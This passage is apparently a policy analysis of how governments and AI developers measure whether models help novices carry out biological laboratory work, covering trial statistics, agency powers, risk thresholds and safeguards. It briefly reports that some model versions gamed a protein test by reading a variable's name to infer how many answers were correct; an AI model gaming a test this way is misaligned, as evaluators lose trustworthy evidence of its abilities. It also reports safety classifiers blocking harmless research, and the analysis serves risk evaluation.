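UK AISI's study of non-experts writing viral recovery protocols found a much larger effect than Active Site's trial did, with an odds ratio of 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The closest comparison in Active Site's trial is virus production, which had an odds ratio of about 1.7 (confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 4.1). The odds ratio was about 1.8 for cell culture, where the models seemed to help most clearly.

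The intervals for the two virus results overlap, so chance could explain part of the difference. The greater difficulty of carrying out a protocol than writing one doesn't by itself explain the rest, because it doesn't necessarily make a model's relative benefit smaller. Suppose that 20% of novices write a feasible protocol with the internet alone, and that a model raises this to 54%, an odds ratio of 4.7. If a third of those people in each group then carry out their protocol, 6.7% of the internet group and 18% of the model group finish. The risk ratio is 2.7 both before and after the laboratory work.

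Fewer people finish difficult lab work, which would make the effect harder to detect. Researchers would need about 130 people per group to reliably detect a difference between 6.7% and 18%, and Active Site's trial had about 76 per group. A trial of that size could easily miss a benefit as large as the one in the written study.

The relative benefit can shrink only if something else differs between the groups. People who got their protocol from a model may have understood it less well and so carried it out less successfully. The internet group may also have caught up. Active Site's participants could try again for weeks, so someone with a bad plan might see it fail and find a better one, whereas a short writing exercise doesn't provide that feedback. The two studies also used different people, models and measures of success, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

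UK AISI could ask novices to write a protocol for a harmless task and then try to carry it out. Researchers could then see how many people in each group failed because of a flawed protocol and how many because of mistakes in carrying it out. It isn't clear whether the institute has its own laboratory for this or would need a partner.

The institute should have the money. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026. That is about $160 million, or 16 times what CAISSI gets in a year, although the British money may have to last several years and pay for tests of many other risks. Reid describes UK AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates frontier models. It has no legal power to demand a model, so its access depends on developers' cooperation.

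### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The same announcement included the AI Biosecurity Lab, whose first tasks are defensive and don't include uplift trials, though it could take them on later. According to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab's mission includes improving Britain's ability to "understand, prevent, detect and respond to" biological threats, including those that AI makes possible. Measuring uplift would fit under understanding and prevention. The lab will also have access to suitable models, because OpenAI is offering its most capable relevant ones through a biodefence programme. Google DeepMind says it will look to provide access to Gemini.

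However, that access is for defensive research. A scientist designing a vaccine needs a model that answers difficult biology questions, and an uplift trial could use some of the same access. But a trial may also need people with no biology training to use a model with all its safeguards removed. A developer could reasonably refuse that under a programme meant for trusted experts, so the lab would probably need a separate agreement.

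The wider programme also includes the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, all of which have specialised biological laboratories. The government is separately investing £1 billion in such facilities, according to its *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. Britain therefore has an AI testing institute that has studied novices, as well as state laboratories experienced with dangerous pathogens, but as in the United States, someone would have to bring them together.

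UK AISI is better suited to lead a trial because it already has the methods and doesn't rely on credits from the developers it tests. The new lab or the state laboratories could provide benches and safety staff. Eastern Eye reports that details of the new lab's remit and operations have yet to emerge, so the government could still choose this arrangement.

### The European Union's legal power

The EU has much stronger legal powers than either country. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act that cover general-purpose models. The AI Office, the Commission department responsible for them, can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer is following the Act if the documents it has requested aren't enough. A systemic risk is one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel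 of independent scientists can trigger an investigation by issuing an alert.

For such an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

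As worded, the EU AI Act would let the Commission appoint experts to compare novices working with and without a model, because it doesn't limit evaluations to benchmarks. The developer would have to provide access to the model. CAISI and UK AISI would first have to persuade the developer to do so.

The power is less suited to routine testing before release. The Commission has to consult a board of national representatives and give the developer its reasons and a deadline. The Act's main duties for developers apply once a model is on the EU market, so novices across Europe could already be using a model while the Commission studies how much it helps them. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

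The AI Office also needs people who can do the tests. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety in six areas, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Contractors can use the money to build benchmarks and analyse threats, but it isn't clear whether the biological contract covers studies with people or any laboratory work. The whole €9 million would pay for only about five laboratory trials the size of Active Site's.

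### Specialised biological models

Most of these bodies' published work concerns general models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Governments also have to decide what to do about AI models trained on biological data such as DNA sequences. Hopkins argues that language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while some biological models could also help make one worse than anything in nature. The distinction is becoming less clear because language models can now operate biological models.

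Hopkins wants CAISSI to offer evaluations to the developers of a few biological models. She proposes choosing the models partly by their training data, because a small model trained on the right data may be more worrying than a larger general one. Her example is Evo 2, which took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and was the largest biological model when she wrote in 2025.

Governments that use a training-compute threshold like the EU's to choose which models to test would miss Evo 2. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Evo 2 used less than a quarter of that. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but a model like Evo 2, which handles only biological sequences, may not count as general-purpose.

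A novice trial would also be a poor test of a biological model used on its own, since a beginner wouldn't know what to ask it to design. A better trial would study trained biologists, and someone might have to make a harmless design to test whether it works. National laboratories could do this, but it isn't clear whether any government does it regularly.

### What governments share

A small country could save money by using another government's results. Ten governments and public bodies already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* reports that the members have agreed on key practices for automated tests and listed the questions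 they haven't settled.

Automated tests are the easiest to share, because a member can rerun the same questions and compare scores. Laboratory trials are harder to repeat, but members could split one between them. A trial large enough to detect a doubling, for example, would need only 71 people from each of ten members. Each site would need its own control group, since novices in Singapore and Canada may differ in education and laboratory experience. All the sites would also need to use the same version of the model and the same harmless task. The network is not known to be planning such a trial.

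The table compares the five bodies. "Not established" means that public information doesn't settle the point.

| | CAISSI (US) | Energy Department laboratories (US) | UK AISI | AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Yes | Help develop them through TRAINS | Yes | Not among its first tasks | Through contractors |
| Written studies with people | Draft guidance; own studies not established | Not established | Yes | Not established | Not established |
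| Physical laboratory work on uplift | Not established | Yes, a ten-person pilot | Protocol checks; novice trials not established | Not among its first tasks | Not established |
| Access to models | Agreements with five developers, often with reduced safeguards | Through CAISSI or their own agreements | Voluntary, sometimes before release | Promised by OpenAI and Anthropic for defensive work | Can demand it |
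| Facilities | NIST has laboratories; use for AI tests not established | Biology laboratories and classified computing | Own laboratory not established | Own laboratory not established; state laboratories are partners | Not established |
| Money | $10 million a year | Amount for AI testing not established | About $80 million a year, with £120 million more announced | £100 million public, up to £200 million from companies | Bids invited for about €9 million across six areas |
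| Biology staff for AI testing | Not established | Four scientists wrote the pilot paper; current number not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | None | None | Can require access, impose fines and restrict a model |
| Publication | Methods, but recent model results withheld | Pilot published; classified work secret | Publishes trends and some model results | Not established | Not established |

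## What makes a laboratory evaluation useful to policymakers?

A laboratory trial is most useful to policymakers if they decide beforehand what result would change their minds, and if they have a faster test to rely on until the trial finishes. A trial takes months, while developers often decide whether to release a model within days or weeks. For now, developers set biological risk levels mainly from written tests and expert judgement, and hands-on trials contribute little.

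### Slow trials and fast releases

In his essay for METR, Luca Righetti writes that AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. By the time the results appeared six months later, many people had stopped using the models tested.

Results from the control arm go out of date more slowly, because a new model release doesn't by itself change what novices can do with the internet alone. Righetti says experts disagreed strongly about this before the trial. They now have a baseline for interpreting later trials, although those trials will still need their own control arms.

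A finding of uplift also stays useful for longer than a finding of no uplift. If novices did much better with a 2025 model, officials can expect a stronger 2026 model to help at least as much, unless its developer has improved the safeguards. A finding that the 2025 model didn't help novices leaves open whether the stronger one would.

Many policy decisions also take longer than a model release. In a RAND podcast (2026), Steph Guerra describes a biosecurity strategy that has nine protections because an attacker might get round any one of them. A trial that finishes too late to affect a release can still help officials decide how much to spend on the other protections.

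### How developers decide without a trial

OpenAI and Anthropic both assign their models biological risk levels, which help determine the safeguards. OpenAI rates a model High if it could give novices meaningful help, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole engineering process on its own.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why the company rated that model High in September. OpenAI suspects that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, so it used four written tests of those subjects and based the thresholds on experts' scores.

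| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (the VCT questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper limit on what the model knows. It changes the result of the tacit knowledge test, where Astra got about 38 of 60 questions right and declined to answer about 16 fully. To reach the threshold, Astra would have needed to know ten of those 16 answers, which is plausible because it got about 38 of the other 44 right.

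As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High because three of the four adjusted scores are above their thresholds. But it thinks the tacit knowledge test and the test on unpublished protocols may be saturated, and is considering retiring both. That would leave one test above its threshold and one below.

OpenAI also cites earlier wet-lab uplift studies as part of its evidence and says further studies may eventually change its conclusion. Since the rating is a precaution, a reassuring trial could presumably lead the company to lower it.

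For the Critical level, OpenAI asked Astra to predict the results of experiments that scientists had already done, such as how changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four current tests. The correct answers came from real laboratories, but nobody used Astra in a laboratory as part of the tests. OpenAI describes its approach to the thresholds as preliminary, and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

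Anthropic has two levels, CB-1 for known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and no improvement on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models.

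The decision on Opus 5.5 therefore depends heavily on the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, which relied mostly on the judgement of a few experts. Anthropic had already called its decision that Mythos 5, the model before that, was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

Comparing each model with the last is quick, but it can miss gradual improvement. The fifth model may be far better than the first, even if each was only modestly better than the one before and no single comparison looked alarming. Checking for specific weaknesses, as Anthropic did, protects against this better than comparing overall scores.

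Comparisons between models can also be hard to reconcile with their safeguards. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology, and asks why the related Fable 5 needed stricter biological safeguards than Opus 5. Anthropic attributed the difference to other weaknesses in Opus 5, such as overcomplicating tasks.

Hands-on laboratory trials have played little visible part in Anthropic's ratings. In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic listed ten kinds of biological evidence: seven sets of tasks for the model, two red-teaming exercises, one of them with CAISI, and one trial with people, which was a written exercise.

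Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that outside groups, including Frontier Design and METR, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. But in the system card's summary, Anthropic cites outside testing to support its conclusion about AI research but not its conclusion about biology.

### Combining trials with benchmarks

Neither the Los Alamos team nor Righetti thinks developers can run a laboratory trial for every release. Both propose using occasional trials to improve the quick tests that developers run each time, but in different ways.

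Romero-Severson and colleagues propose starting with one or more large trials to identify exactly where and how the model helped people. Researchers would then recreate those situations in text, video and sound, and use them to test current and future models.

Researchers could base such a test on the red-button mistake by showing a model a particular machine, asking how to start it, and deducting marks if the answer mentions a control that isn't there. They could also take vague questions from the Active Site trial and check whether a model asks for missing information before it answers. The reanalysis that found fewer mistakes in 2026 models' answers was a step toward such a test.

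These tests would cover only what earlier trials had revealed, so they could miss new ways that models help people. Developers could also train models on the same situations, which might raise scores without making the models more useful to a novice.

In a proposal for METR, Righetti suggests continuing to use benchmarks for each release and running a trial about twice a year to check what the scores mean. Suppose a government wants stricter safeguards on any model that raises novices' success rate on a harmless proxy task by 10 percentage points. At first it has only a benchmark on which experts score 30%, so it worries about every model that scores higher. It then pays for three trials, each comparing 300 people who have a model with 300 who don't. The results below are invented.

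| Model tested | Benchmark score | Success without model | Success with model | Gain | Top of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 7 points |
| Second | 60% | 10% | 16% | 6 points | 11 points |
| Third | 70% | 10% | 24% | 14 points | 20 points |

A gain of 10 points is halfway between the results for the second and third models, which corresponds to a benchmark score of 65%. Officials could therefore raise their threshold from 30% to 65%. If a developer then finished a model that scored 68%, officials would predict a gain of about 12 points and could ask for stricter safeguards before the next trial.

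That threshold doesn't account for chance. The second model's true gain could be above 10 points, even though the trial measured only 6. More cautious officials could use the top of each interval instead, which reaches 10 points at a score of about 57%. Larger trials would narrow the intervals, so officials could clear more models with the same confidence. With trials the size of Active Site's, the interval for even the first model would extend to about 12 points, so officials couldn't clear it.

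The score would no longer reliably predict the gain if something other than the model's knowledge changed how much it helped. A better camera interface could increase the gain without changing the score, and training on similar questions could raise the score but not the gain. Officials also shouldn't assume that the pattern continues beyond the tested range, since a model that scores 85% might help far more than the first three results suggest.

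The next trial would test the link, which is one reason to repeat the trials. If the model that scored 68% raised the success rate by 3 points, or by 25, officials should stop relying on the threshold until they understood why. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that a single trial can't provide a lasting baseline for AI systems, because the models and their interfaces change too quickly.

### Money and people

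METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. That falls between the estimated costs of two well-known benchmarks, the VCT ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million).

Comparing the cost of one trial with that of one benchmark makes trials look cheaper than they are. Developers can rerun a benchmark on a new model for little more than the cost of computing, but each trial needs new participants, so two a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million. Righetti replies that much of a benchmark's value comes from showing that models are still worse than experts, and that most benchmarks lose this value within months. If LAB-Bench kept that value for six months, it cost the equivalent of $5.8 million a year. On the same assumption, the VCT cost only $0.8 million a year, so his argument is much stronger for expensive benchmarks. He also leaves out that benchmarks remain useful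 for ranking models.

Righetti thinks a lack of skilled people is a bigger obstacle than a lack of money, especially people who are good at running a trial's daily operations. Active Site's trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit 153 participants before the eight weeks in the laboratory began. If every trial took that long, starting one every six months would require three teams working at once, or about a dozen people.

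Righetti expects later trials to be faster because the organisers have learned a lot. He helped run the trial and uses the essay to recruit for Active Site, so he has an interest in the argument. A dozen people isn't many for a government, and higher salaries would attract some of them. But hardly anyone has run such a trial, and a government can't quickly hire people with that experience, so it has a good reason to keep a team together between trials.

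### Say which threat the trial is about

Guerra divides the risks into three kinds. AI could help someone acquire a biological weapon, get around the controls on materials, or design something that doesn't exist in nature. A laboratory trial with novices addresses only part of the first risk, so a useful trial report would list the steps the trial left out.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that researchers add obstacles, such as a time limit, missing materials or mislabelled samples, once they have described the attacker they have in mind. This would let them make an ordinary task harder without replacing it with a more dangerous one.

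The description of the attacker may be wrong. A reassuring result for a lone beginner could distract officials from the risk posed by a small group of graduates. But any choice of task and participants assumes some kind of attacker, even if the evaluators don't describe one. Putting that assumption in writing lets critics object before anyone spends money on the evaluation.

Righetti thinks the Active Site result is informative about many other threats, partly because models that do well on benchmarks in one field tend to do well in others. But that pattern concerns what models know, and novices may still find it much easier to use that knowledge for some tasks than for others.

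### Choose the threshold before seeing the data

The Active Site trial's main result could support different decisions, depending on how large a gain officials had decided would require action. Its interval included gains of up to 6.9 percentage points, which could have reassured officials with a threshold of 10 points about those models and tasks, but not those with a threshold of 5. Officials who set the threshold after seeing the data could pick one that justified what they already wanted to do.

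Romero-Severson and colleagues think regulators can do without a single yes-or-no answer, and a rule set in advance doesn't have to give one. For example, officials could tighten safeguards if the whole interval is above the threshold and leave them alone if it is all below. If the interval includes the threshold, they could keep existing precautions and collect more data. Publishing forecasts in advance also helps, because experts can't claim afterwards that they expected a result they hadn't forecast.

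The rule also has to cover how to count refusals, because that choice changed Astra's score on the virology test by about seven points. SecureBio excluded refusals and got a score of 57.8% for a pre-release version.

Developers can still change a threshold they set in advance. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help attackers make new weapons. It is now whether the model can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, and objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card even though it called it a revision in its policy.

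The change in wording may have affected a classification within weeks. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed it below CB-2. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have placed the model above CB-2.

Some changes are justified. OpenAI retired one of its protein tests partly because some versions of the model had used a variable's name to work out how many answers were correct. It reported Astra's results on that test one last time, alongside the results on its replacements. Any developer that changes a threshold could similarly publish the result under both the old and new thresholds, so that outsiders can see whether the change affected the decision.

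Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also placed less emphasis on whether a model passes a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of part of the Mythos Preview card. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single number leaves out, but outsiders will find it harder to say that the company has broken its own rule.

### Build safeguards early

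If a developer starts building safeguards only after a trial finds uplift, people could use a dangerous model for months without safeguards. Righetti estimates that recent classifiers for weapons-related conversations took teams of engineers months to develop. He recommends that companies build and test safeguards early, and decide in advance which trial results would require the safeguards to work reliably. OpenAI did something like this in 2025, when it began adding safeguards before its models reached the High level.

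Early safeguards can block a lot of useful work. In August 2026, about two months after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Until then, the safeguards had blocked researchers with harmless requests. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

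Righetti replies that developers learn from real use which blocks are unnecessary, so they should start learning before the safeguards become essential. Developers can also make exceptions for people they have checked, as Anthropic does through its verification programme for the life sciences.

### Publish a summary and keep the dangerous details secret

Policymakers need to know how a trial worked before they can interpret its result. A public summary could describe the participants, the model versions and whether the safeguards were on. It could also give the success rates for both groups, with uncertainty intervals, and the threshold chosen in advance. A classified annex could contain the participants' conversations with the model, the points where it helped most, and the reasons for thinking the task resembles a real threat.

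A report's public summary might sound more reassuring than its restricted annex. Los Alamos's July 2025 news summary of its pilot, for example, didn't mention the control group, although the scientists' paper later reported that group's results in full. A government could reduce this risk by letting a security-cleared outside assessor read both documents and publish a short statement on whether they agree. The same problem arises when developers redact their own reports. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the scope of redactions among recent changes to the company's policy.

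Another objection is that an attacker could use even a bare success rate to choose a model. Officials could delay naming the model until its developer has strengthened the safeguards, much as security researchers delay publishing a software flaw until someone has fixed it.

### Stricter rules for models that nobody can recall

Righetti limits his proposal for twice-yearly trials to releases that a developer can meaningfully reverse. If a company runs a model on its own servers and a trial later finds large uplift, the company can tighten the safeguards. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. With an open-weight model, the developer can't tighten the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded.

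A government could therefore set a lower benchmark threshold for open-weight models. In the invented example, it might accept a score of up to 65% for a model that stays on the company's servers, but only 57% for one that anyone can download. A developer that wanted to release the weights of a higher-scoring model would have to wait for a trial. Testers would also need to account for the possibility that other people will train an open-weight model on biological data after its release.

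Restricting open-weight models would make scientists more dependent on a few companies, and a rule in one country won't stop a developer in another. If people can already download a model that is just as good at biology, blocking a second one achieves little. These are reasons to judge a new model by how much it adds to what is already available. A trial could measure this by giving one group the new model and another the best existing open-weight model.

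The timing problem may also be easier to solve for open-weight models. When a closed model is the first to reach a given benchmark score, researchers can run a trial with it straight away and use the result when an open-weight model reaches the same score. This works only if researchers finish the trial before an open-weight model catches up.
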